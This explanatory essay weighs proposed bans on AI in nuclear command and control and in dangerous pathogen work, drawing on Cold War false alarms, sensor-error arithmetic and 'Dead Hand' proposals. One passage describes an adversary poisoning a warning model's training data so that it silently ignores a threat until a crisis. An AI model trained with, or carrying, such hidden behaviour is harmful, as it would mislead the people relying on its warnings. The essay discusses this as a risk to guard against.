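# Keeping AI out of nuclear command and dangerous pathogen work: proposals for absolute limits

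## What nuclear command and pathogen laboratories do, and who wants AI kept out

Campaigners, legislators and some governments want absolute limits on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions to use nuclear weapons and in work with pathogens that could cause a pandemic. These hard limits, which campaigners call red lines, would forbid a use of AI whatever benefit it might bring. The nuclear proposals concern nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, sensors, computers and links through which a state warns of attack, decides on nuclear use and sends orders. The biological proposals concern a looser set of things, including laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens, AI models that design proteins or genomes, and companies that make DNA to order.

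UN Secretary-General António Guterres supports the demand to keep AI out of nuclear command. In November 2026 he told the Security Council that combining AI with NC3 was a recipe for catastrophe and that humans alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), the military command responsible for American nuclear forces, also says that a human must make that decision, but its commanders want AI in many of the systems that lead up to it. Most of the dispute is about those systems.

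### A suspected attack, minute by minute

The United States has described its NC3 more openly than any other nuclear-armed state, so it is the clearest example. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, including satellites, radars, flying command posts and receivers aboard bombers. The Pentagon divides the work into five functions. Situation monitoring means gathering and assessing information about threats and friendly forces. Planning produces the attack options. Decision-making is the consultation when leaders consider using or moving nuclear weapons. Force direction covers the orders to launch, stop or disable them, and force management keeps crews and equipment ready. The whole system must meet the "always/never" requirement that the weapons always work when the president orders their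 use and never go off otherwise.

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) shows how these functions fit together in a timeline of a hypothetical Russian attack on the United States with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Bruce Blair had been a missile launch officer before he became a scholar of nuclear command. The missiles leave their silos at minute zero. About a minute later, an American infrared satellite detects the hot plume from their engines, which burn for four to seven minutes, and instantly transmits the data to warning crews at several sites, including NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches for attack on North America. By minute four, the crews must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that nuclear missiles are on the way. People therefore make the first judgment in the chain, using about three minutes of data from one kind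 of sensor.

If the answer is medium or high, the next five minutes are spent reaching the president and dialling in whichever advisers can be found. At about minute nine the STRATCOM commander briefs the president. The briefing takes roughly a minute and has to cover the threat, the response options, their consequences (mainly civilian deaths in Russia) and a recommendation. Ground radars don't pick up the missiles in mid-flight until between minutes ten and fifteen. This matters because radar works on a different physical principle from an infrared satellite, so a fault in one is unlikely to appear in the other. Meanwhile, computers update their predictions of where the warheads will land.

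The president then has until about minute seventeen. The advisers on the call have no vote. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), General John Hyten, a former STRATCOM commander, described his job as giving advice and said the authority to order a launch lies with the president. Blair says the advisers listen passively unless the president asks for their views, and that some have failed to join the call in time, in both exercises and real events.

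After deciding, the president names an option to the Pentagon war room and proves his or her identity with a code. By minute 20, the war room has sent the crews a launch order half the length of a tweet. The crews check that it is genuine, set the targets and unlock the missiles, which leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27. *Launching Missiles*, from the National Museum of the US Air Force, says that underground crews for the older Minuteman II heard an alarm and a coded message over the loudspeakers, checked the message, and then unlocked a small red steel safe. The first Russian warheads arrive between minutes 27 and 30. American submarines start firing at about minute 35, and bombers take eight hours or more to reach the point where they can attack.

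Estimates of how long the president would have to think vary. Blair's schedule leaves about seven minutes after the first briefing. A graphic from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, gives two or three minutes at best. *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time*, a brief hosted by the same organisation, allows at most twelve. The estimates probably differ because they allow different amounts of time for confirming that the attack is real. A missile fired from a submarine near the coast would leave less time to decide, since it could arrive in about ten to fifteen minutes.

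All these figures assume a president who wants to fire the land-based missiles before they are destroyed, and there is a serious argument that this assumption is misleading. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study Congress ordered in 2018, drew on 33 interviews with past and present officials and other specialists. Chambers and colleagues object to the usual picture of an automatic sequence from warning to launch. In their account, officials go back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, and a launch is possible but not the default. The acute time pressure applies to ICBMs because their silos cannot move, whereas submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off and wait. Several successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on the ability to launch on warning.

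Chambers and colleagues think the president is more likely to face an adversary's use of nuclear weapons in a regional war, with hours or days to respond. They still accept that a massive Russian strike on American nuclear forces would leave only minutes, and they recommend keeping the ability to respond that fast. But if they are right about which crisis is more likely, AI software that summarises intelligence and ranks options could matter more than software that speeds up radar tracking by seconds, because the president would have hours to use it.

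### Older automation and trained models

Machines already do a lot of this work. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) points out that current American early-warning systems use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches. Such automation dates back to the 1950s, when a computer network called SAGE linked radar warning to the centres that directed fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. Most of the older automation follows rules that engineers wrote, such as raising an alert when a sensor reading crosses a set value. An inspector can read such a rule and predict what it will do with a given input, although faulty parts and mistaken inputs can still cause false alarms.

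A trained model works differently. Developers show it many examples and adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until its outputs are good enough, without writing the rules themselves. What the model has learned is then hard to work out from those numbers. It can pick out patterns that no engineer would have thought to specify, but it can also fail in odd ways when given inputs unlike its examples. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025) notes that there has been no nuclear conflict since 1945 to learn from, so developers would have to rely on simulated data.

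The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", entered service in 1985 and belongs to the older kind. Soviet officers who worked on it later said that the leadership would first switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then monitor Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions, such as ground shock, flashes of light and radiation. If the sensors registered explosions and the links to the high command were down, authority to launch passed to a small duty crew in a deep bunker. That crew could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles. By these accounts, Soviet planners considered a version with no crew and decided against it. A commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still operational.

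(The United States had a partial counterpart. Cortino and Murphy describe a rocket system from 1961 that could broadcast launch codes if leaders lost their normal means of sending them. It was a backup transmitter, with no logic for deciding that the leaders were dead.)

Perimeter makes a ban harder to draft. A rule against "AI" in nuclear command would probably not cover it, because it follows a checklist, yet it comes closer to launch by machine than any publicly known use of trained models in American NC3. The same rule, read strictly, would forbid a small trained filter that removes noise from a radar signal. The Future of Life Institute lists uncertainty about what AI adds to ordinary automation among the reasons the five nuclear-weapon States recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty may find it hard to agree on a framework.

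### AI in American, Chinese and Russian nuclear command

The firmest public evidence on the United States concerns its intentions. STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress included a section on AI and NC3 for the first time. In it General Anthony Cotton, then the commander, called AI "central" to modernising the system, according to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*. He wanted AI to process data, help share information quickly with allies, and provide decision support, meaning software that informs, ranks or recommends options while a human formally decides. Human judgment would remain the final authority. In October 2024 Cotton had similarly promised that AI would bring "decision advantage" and asked for "a human decision in the loop", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World*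 (2025).

His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has kept to this course. Salem, in *STRATCOM*, reports that in an August 2026 speech Correll listed the modernisation of NC3 and the integration of AI and autonomous systems among several things the Pentagon was doing at once. Listing them together does not establish that the AI is going into NC3.

The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for connecting all its forces in one command network includes a "make sense" pillar, in which AI sorts and analyses incoming information. One of the strategy's lines of effort is to integrate NC3 with that network. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites the strategy as a concrete case of AI and NC3 coming together. Most NC3 systems serve conventional missions as well as nuclear ones, a condition specialists call entanglement. AI software that the military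 buys for conventional war could therefore end up informing a nuclear decision, even if no one intended it to.

Beyond this, the evidence is inferential, as Saltini and colleagues acknowledge. They write that it is "reasonable to assume" integration is already underway, then call it highly likely. They expect AI to appear first in decision support and in strategic warning, where it could combine readings from many sensors to tell warheads from decoys and cut false alarms. They expect adaptive targeting, the rapid updating of target lists, to follow. Part of their case rests on agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic have made with the US nuclear weapons establishment, but these are weak evidence about the chain from satellite to president. OpenAI's partners are the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which design and maintain warheads and do not run the warning network. Anthropic's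 project evaluated what its model could do in the nuclear domain and what risks it posed there.

AI work on systems related to NC3 is easier to document. In September 2026 the Pentagon was looking for AI to identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior officers also see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield. Missile defence and nuclear warning depend on many of the same sensors, so a model trained to classify tracks for one could easily supply results to the other, though this is again an inference, if a fairly safe one. The Air Force project in TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI* deals with Minuteman III maintenance records scattered over some 60 disconnected systems,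 not with launch decisions.

Very little is public about China and Russia. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, states that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to bring AI tools into their nuclear command systems. Daryl Kimball, who writes for the Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, may well be right, but he names no Chinese or Russian system. Saltini and colleagues observe that China has a simpler NC3 with no Cold War hardware to refit, so it could adopt new technology quickly, but this is poor evidence that it has deployed a model. Russia's best-documented automation is still Perimeter. Nobody has publicly identified a trained model that now operates in the warning or decision chain of any of the three countries, but this is little reassurance because secrecy would hide one if it existed.

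### Dangerous pathogens, design tools and made-to-order DNA

Nine governments own all the world's nuclear command systems. Biological research takes place in universities, companies, hospitals and state institutes worldwide, which means many more people would have to obey a limit on AI there.

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, each with more barriers than the last between the organism and the outside world. Level 1 is roughly a teaching laboratory. Level 3 is for microbes that can cause serious or fatal disease when people inhale them, such as the bacterium behind tuberculosis, and the air in these rooms flows inward so that it cannot drift out. Level 4 is for agents such as the Ebola and Nipah viruses, which kill a large share of the people they infect. Staff there typically wear sealed suits with their own air supply. A "high-containment laboratory" is one at level 3 or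 4. The level describes only the precautions, so the same room can be used to test a vaccine or to study how a virus might spread better.

Some scientists deliberately make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Many people call this gain-of-function research, although the term also covers much harmless work. In the best-known case, which became public in 2011, two groups altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Supporters say such experiments help health authorities recognise a threatening strain in nature. Critics reply that an accident, or someone copying the published method, could start the kind of pandemic the work is meant to prevent.

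A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data, such as protein sequences or whole genomes, whereas a chatbot learns mainly from text. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence. Evo, from the Arc Institute in California, proposes new stretches of genetic code. General chatbots raise a slightly different concern because their explanations and troubleshooting could help novices most, while a design tool mainly helps someone who already knows what to ask it for. This distinction has become less clear as general models have learned to operate specialist tools for users. Specialists use the word "uplift" for how much AI improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the same person without it.

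A pathogen designed on a computer can't infect anyone until somebody makes it, and two developments have made that easier. The first is automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments from written instructions, sometimes for remote customers. An AI model can write the instructions and read the results. The second is DNA synthesis. Companies make genetic material from sequences that customers send, and benchtop machines let laboratories print their own. DNA synthesis screening means checking the orders companies receive, and the customers who place them, for danger. Many biological proposals focus on synthesis because it turns a digital file into a physical substance and because a fairly small number of companies handle much of the trade.

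### Red lines, thresholds and the Global Call

Proposals to limit AI in these fields can restrict how a model is used or what it is able to do. A ban on letting an AI model order a nuclear launch would be a limit on use, binding whoever runs the command system. Forbidding the release of any model able to guide a novice to a pandemic pathogen would limit capability, and the developer would have to comply whatever its customers intended. Limits on use suit nuclear command because a government can keep a very capable model off one particular network. In biology, a developer has little idea which of its users work in which laboratories, which is a reason to restrict what the model can do for anybody.

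The best-known campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, makes the same distinction. It separates red lines on AI "uses" from red lines on AI "behaviors", meaning what the systems can do. The French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society manage the campaign, which opened for signature in September 2025 as the UN General Assembly met in New York. Armangau (2025), in *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*, counted more than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations among the first signatories. The figures have since passed 300 and 90. Signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and two leading figures in genetic engineering, Jennifer Doudna and George Church.

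The campaign endorses no particular red line and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but it does give examples. Among uses of AI, it suggests forbidding governments to let AI launch nuclear weapons or make "critical command-and-control decisions". It says the United States and China have already agreed to this, which overstates their agreement. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted by Cortino and Murphy. That wording covers the launch decision but leaves open who or what may assess the warning that precedes it.

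Biology gets much less attention. The Call's opening text warns of engineered pandemics, but its only relevant example is a ban on deploying AI that helps anyone develop weapons of mass destruction or that breaches the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. The Call lists this ban under behaviors, so it is aimed at what models can do and would not keep AI out of any laboratory. The Call offers no specific rule for high-containment work, design tools or DNA orders.

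The Call and related documents also sometimes confuse a hard limit with a risk threshold, which is a level of danger at which extra obligations begin. At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, leading companies promised to set levels at which the risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A company that installs good enough safeguards may therefore carry on, which a hard limit would not allow. The campaign nonetheless presents company policies as red lines already in operation, and cites OpenAI's undertaking to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. This is a threshold, because development can resume once the safeguards are specified. An article on the OECD's AI policy site likewise quotes an expert statement from Singapore that uses "red lines" and "risk thresholds" interchangeably. The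 difference matters in practice because under a threshold the dispute is over whether the safeguards are adequate, and the developer usually knows more about that than the regulator does.

Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), the press release for the launch, asks governments to reach an international agreement on "do-not-cross" limits by the end of 2026. The Call's main text adds that the limits should be operational, with robust enforcement. The campaign's own list of next steps is more modest. It includes a General Assembly resolution that welcomes red lines and invites negotiations, or a joint statement by willing ministers that starts talks on a treaty, either of which would be the beginning of an agreement.

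Even that looks very unlikely in the weeks that remain. Support at the UN has grown louder, and the human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines in September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But the same month President Trump told the General Assembly that his country would have nothing to do with any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of the forums where the campaign had hoped red lines would be defined, met in Geneva in July and is not scheduled to meet again until May 2027. According to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026), Guterres asked in November for AI safeguards within a year, which moves his own target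 to late 2027.

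## Deciding whether AI should be barred from nuclear decisions

Supporters of a hard limit have to show that AI would make nuclear war more likely, or that it would add a danger nobody can measure well enough to accept. Showing that AI makes mistakes is not enough, because the radars, computers and officers in the current system make them too. Both sides argue from the same few false alarms of the Cold War.

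### The alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

Shortly before 9 a.m. on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, recounts that missile crews received a preliminary warning and at least ten fighters took off. So did the president's airborne command post, without the president. Within minutes, officers had reviewed the raw satellite data and checked with the radar stations, and neither source showed an attack. Simulated data had got into the live warning system. The NORAD commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). (The title refers to a well-known story that the alarm woke President Carter's national security adviser at three in the morning, which doesn't fit the time Forden gives.)

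The Soviet Union had a very similar accident the year before. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes a radar commander who ran his computer in training mode for a visiting party official without telling his superiors. An alarm about a Chinese attack reached the General Staff. The early-warning army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the imaginary missiles were due to land.

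The American alarms of June 1980 had a different cause. Hart and Goldwater (1980) reconstructed the night of 3 June for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. SAC sent its bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines and telephoned NORAD, where the staff had no sign of a launch. The display cleared, then showed Soviet ICBMs. A little later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles as well.

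Within minutes all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. No satellite or radar had detected anything, the numbers didn't fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different attacks. The cause was a faulty chip. NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go, and the chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. NORAD's staff could not see what they were sending. Three days later, while trying to find the fault, they set off the same alarm again.

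Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been at all close to starting a nuclear war. Congress's auditors at the GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both can be true, because a premature reaction, such as a bomber taking off too early, can be reversed before it leads to war.

A machine could have done some of what people did that night. Comparing the display with the sensors, and one post's display with another's, is simple to automate, and NORAD later added programs to check that each outgoing message matched its source. The SAC controller was following instructions to alert the bombers at any indication of attack. SAC later changed those instructions so that under most conditions he would compare the two sources of data first. But suspicion of the display itself would have been hard to program in advance, because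 the fault lay in a part of the system that nobody was monitoring.

The response to the 1983 alarm depended more on one person's judgment. On the night of 26 September, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, then several more. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But operators could also see the satellite's picture, which did not confirm a launch. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false.

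Petrov later said that he thought an attack out of nowhere unlikely and knew the system was new and unreliable. Forden quotes him as also telling interviewers that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". Ground radars showed nothing, according to Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It*. The satellite had detected sunlight reflected off high clouds when the sun, the satellite and the American missile fields lined up. A program trained to recognise missile plumes would have had no information about how wars start unless its designers had supplied it.

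Podvig doubts the popular story that Petrov saved the world by refusing to pass on the alarm. The computer had apparently already sent the alarm up the whole chain of command, Petrov's assessment followed it, and officers higher up would probably have recognised the error without him. If they had believed the alarm, they would at most have issued a "preliminary command", which opens the channels for a launch order but launches nothing. Soviet procedure then called for waiting until nuclear explosions on Soviet soil confirmed the attack. Forden is more worried, because a glint that looked like hundreds of missiles might have led to a mistaken launch, and Petrov's best argument would not have applied in that case.

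Podvig's account is the better documented of the two, and it suggests a different lesson. He thinks the decision not to rely on launching on warning was perhaps the most important safeguard, and he gives some credit to the operators' distrust of their equipment. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert, and only one obeyed. A more reliable system would produce fewer false orders, but its operators would have less reason to doubt the ones it did produce.

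### How far to believe an alarm

Simple arithmetic shows why that doubt was sensible. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 1,000,000. A sensor detects 99.9% of real attacks, and on 1 day in 10,000 it gives a false alarm. It sounds excellent. Over 100 million days there would be about 100 attacks, nearly all of which it would detect, and about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore be real about 1% of the time. Formally,

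P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0099.

If a second sensor of the same quality is added and its errors are independent of the first's, both would give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days, so a double alarm would signal a real attack about 99% of the time. This is why warning systems combine infrared satellites with radar. If the second sensor instead repeated half of the first's false alarms, there would be about 5,000 joint false alarms over the same 100 million days, and a double alarm would be real only about 2% of the time.

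| Warning arrangement | False alarms in 100 million days | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | 1% |
| Two sensors, independent errors | 1 | 99% |
| Two sensors, second repeats 1% of the first's false alarms | About 100 | 50% |
| Two sensors, second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 5,000 | 2% |
| Two sensors with a tenth as many false alarms each, second repeats half of the first's | 500 | 17% |

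The last row matters most for AI. Trained models might cut each sensor's false alarms by nine-tenths. But if the same model, or two models trained on the same data, interprets both sensors, they can fail together, which makes the pair much worse than two mediocre sensors that fail separately. A developer who tested the sensors one at a time would see the improvement but miss this problem.

Real warning systems are noisier than the example. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, plus 147 held to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. Four of the 147 went on to the next level, a threat assessment conference. They were set off by a real Soviet training launch, a decaying rocket body, the simulated attack and the bad chip. None reached the level that would bring in the president.

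The chance of an attack also varies. In a grave crisis it might be 1 in 1,000 for that day, and then even a single sensor's alarm would be real 91% of the time. Petrov in effect adjusted for this when he asked himself whether an attack was plausible. A model can do the same if someone gives it the right starting probability, but no one has a good way to estimate that probability, and it can change within hours.

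### The case for a ban

The first argument for a ban is that developers would have to train a model on simulated attacks because there are no real ones to use. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, add that there are few benchmarks for testing such a model, and that a model that does well in simulated scenarios may struggle in real operations. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2025) warns that greater reliance on AI may bring risks from missed attacks as well as from false alarms.

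This argument is weaker for some tasks than for others. American satellites detected every Scud missile that Iraq fired in the 1991 Gulf War, and they regularly detect missile tests and space launches, so there is plenty of real data on what a missile plume looks like. There is no data on how a nuclear attack unfolds once it has started to destroy the sensors, or on how an enemy leader behaves in the hour before ordering one. A model's classification of plumes can therefore be checked fairly well against real launches, but there is no data to check its judgment of whether the country is under attack or what to do about it.

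The second worry is shared errors. The usual safeguard against error is to have several algorithms check one another, but algorithms with different designs can still make the same mistake if they learned from the same simulations. The Future of Life Institute therefore recommends training redundant algorithms on different datasets and comparing their results with a non-AI source of information. Both recommendations are sensible, but with so little real data, it is unclear where several truly different datasets would come from.

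An enemy could also tamper with a model by corrupting its training data so that it ignores a particular threat, and Mennesson and Harjani point out that the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Older systems can be attacked too, but operators can usually tell when a radar has been jammed, whereas a corrupted model can pass every test its owners think to run. A nuclear-armed enemy would mostly want the model to miss threats, since a false alarm could provoke a launch against it, but a terrorist group or a third state might want to cause a false alarm.

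Supporters also fear losing time for leaders to talk to each other. Faster analysis could leave more minutes for thinking, but the Future of Life Institute argues that if both sides use AI to act faster, neither gains, and both may hand more decisions to machines to keep up. The half-hour flight of an ICBM never left much time for diplomacy. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev's protest about the 1979 alarm, which he called "fraught with a tremendous danger", reached Washington five days later. The argument about lost time is stronger for a regional war that develops over hours or days, where a pause can still lead to a ceasefire.

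The argument from accountability is harder to pin down. *Whither Skynet* (O'Brien, 2019) quotes a 1970s IBM training document, which said that a computer can never be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. The argument is more convincing when applied to the decision to launch than to blame after a nuclear war, because a person who will have to live with having ordered millions of deaths has a reason to hesitate. A program doesn't have that reason, and its designers, working years earlier and far away, feel it only faintly.

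All these arguments carry weight because the harm would be irreversible. Missiles in flight cannot be called back. Aviation became safe partly because investigators studied crashes and engineers corrected the faults, but a mistaken launch could well leave no one able to do the same. Irreversibility doesn't settle whether to ban AI, however, because failing to prevent a mistaken launch is just as irreversible. If AI would make false alarms less likely, a ban could lead to the kind of mistaken launch it was meant to prevent.

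### What opponents say

Some opponents think a ban is pointless because it would forbid something no state says it wants. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) collects the relevant statements. Russia told other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

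Kimball replies that national policies can change, and one American text has already become weaker. In its 2023 draft declaration on military AI, the State Department asked governments to keep human control over all actions critical to nuclear decisions, but the current version leaves that out. Giving up a weapon is also easier before anyone has built it and acquired a budget to defend. Still, the objection has some force, because a ban that covers only the launch order would change little in the near term. The more likely problem arises before that order is given. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by the retired general who first led the Pentagon's AI centre, argues that agreement about launch decisions draws attention away from the danger of false confidence in the information leaders receive.

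Others object that AI could improve warning of a nuclear attack. France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a similar reason for opposing a 2025 General Assembly resolution on AI and nuclear command, saying that the text left out AI's potential benefits. Two false alarms, in 1979 and 1980, give this objection some support because better machines helped to end them. Officers could dismiss the warnings on their screens because satellites over the Soviet Union showed no launches.

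O'Brien, who strongly opposes automated launch, gives another example that counts against a broad ban. In 1962, American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a nuclear warhead storage site and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Meanwhile, American commanders were planning to bomb and invade an island whose defenders had nuclear warheads. Software that matched the photographs in time could have prevented a catastrophe, but a ban that covered intelligence analysis would rule it out.

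Supporters of a ban can answer that O'Brien wanted AI only to help people decide, which a narrow ban would allow. They can also insist that if AI is used in warning, at least one channel of evidence stay free of it. But they cannot dismiss the objection, because a rule that kept trained models out of early warning altogether would have a real downside, and anyone proposing one ought to estimate it.

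Humans also err. People put simulated data where it could reach live screens, and a person ran the training program in 1978. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" after the June 1980 alarm and wondered whether the crews could have handled a real attack that followed false data. Kimball himself says the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the few people who can order nuclear use.

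*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command, Control* replies, unusually, that human weakness helped to prevent nuclear war. People hesitate, doubt their instruments and look for reasons not to act. They also fail in different ways, as the thirty command centres showed, whereas thirty copies of one program would all have obeyed or all refused. This is plausible, but the record is too short to prove it. Suppose that people would wrongly launch in response to one serious alarm in five. There would still be a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of no launch in four alarms. The absence of a launch in 1979, in 1983 and on both dates in 1980 is therefore compatible with human judgment being anywhere from excellent to dangerously bad.

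### Automated retaliation as a deterrent

The boldest argument against a ban is that a machine able to retaliate on its own could prevent a nuclear war. Lowther and McGiffin (2019) began *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* with the shrinking time available to decide on a response. A hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at more than five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch, compared with about half an hour for an ICBM. Stealthy cruise missiles could also destroy parts of the command system before anyone noticed them. An enemy might be tempted to launch a surprise attack if it believed it could kill the president or cut the lines of communication before an order went out.

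They considered three other solutions. The United States could build forces that would survive a first strike, strike first itself when intelligence showed an attack coming, or put its own missiles so close to its rivals that they would agree to arms control. They found drawbacks in each and offered a fourth. The president would choose responses in advance, and an AI system would detect the attack, decide which approved response fitted it, and direct the forces. In their article, which Air University has republished, they say they were less concerned with picking the best option than with showing that current plans did not deal with the problem. They also concede that although a program can master Go by playing it repeatedly, nuclear conflict allows no such learning.

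In *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, Lowther and McGiffin (2024) described the design in more detail. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the president the option closest to his earlier choice. In a crisis, he could switch it to automatic and tell the enemy that he had done so. Several algorithms of different design would carry out each function, and data would go forward only if they all agreed. Otherwise a human would step in. They argue that this would improve on the present arrangement because presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises and would face the decision for the first time with less than ten minutes to think. This is a fair criticism of how presidents prepare, but it is a reason to have them practise, which does not require AI.

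The argument is coherent as deterrence theory. A first strike meant to paralyse the enemy makes sense only if it might work, and a system that retaliates even when every leader is dead removes that hope. O'Brien, replying within a month of the 2019 article, disputed the premise. He argued that the new Russian glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ICBM over a long flight, so it gives leaders more time, and that cruise missiles fired from submarines have threatened Washington for decades. American submarines at sea would survive a first strike anyway, and their captains could carry sealed instructions from the president, known as a letter of last resort. More mobile command posts, or a presidential aircraft able to refuel in flight, would also help. He is convincing about glide vehicles and submarines, and the submarines make guaranteed retaliation possible without a machine that decides.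 His case is weaker for a hypersonic missile fired from close to the coast, which could arrive sooner than the older missiles.

O'Brien's more damaging point is that the system's data would be unreliable. In a crisis, an enemy would feed the sensors false information, and once fighting began, the sensors and their links would start to fail. The system therefore needs a rule for missing data. If it treats this as a sign of attack, a conventional strike on a radar or a broken cable could bring it closer to launching. If it ignores missing data, an enemy can prevent retaliation by disabling the sensors first, and the system no longer deters an attack. Requiring the algorithms to agree doesn't help, because the design refers disagreements to a human. The system was switched to automatic in case the humans were dead, so there may be no one to decide.

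The president would also switch to automatic at the worst moment. If the chance of attack on a day of grave crisis is 1 in 1,000, as assumed earlier, one sensor's alarm would still be false one time in eleven. A second, truly independent sensor would make a false alarm very rare, but nobody can count on having two once a war has begun to destroy sensors. Lowther and McGiffin would say that the president remains responsible because he chose the response. But he would have chosen it for an imagined attack, and the machine would decide whether the real attack matched it.

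The automatic version of Perimeter that Soviet planners rejected was close to this. According to Podvig, documents from the 1980s mention the idea of notifying the adversary when the leadership switched it on. Soviet leaders feared an American strike on themselves far more than American leaders had reason to fear a Soviet one, but they still kept a person in the launch chain.

### An absolute rule or a test of risk

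Even if automated launch is a bad idea today, a permanent ban may not be justified. The alternative is to permit any use of AI that lowers the risk of nuclear war and forbid the rest. An article in War on the Rocks, an American national-security magazine, calls the demand for a human in the loop simplistic and proposes a version of this alternative, borrowed from the regulation of civil nuclear power. Analysts would estimate the probability of an accidental launch for a given combination of AI and other systems, and the government would keep it below an acceptable threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* likewise recommends a standard assessment, with stricter oversight where a failure could cause escalation. Lin (2025) would keep meaningful human control but assess AI's risks within a country's whole nuclear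 posture, and suggests using AI to strengthen human oversight.

A strong argument for the risk test is that it addresses what people care about, the chance of nuclear war. An exhausted officer who approves everything can satisfy a rule that requires a human to approve a launch. A risk test would examine the officer, the software and the time available together, and might find that a particular AI filter made a mistaken launch less likely. Refusing that filter for the sake of a simple rule would mean accepting a higher chance of nuclear war. As a loose precedent, Podvig reports that Soviet designers wanted the probability of an unauthorised launch to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

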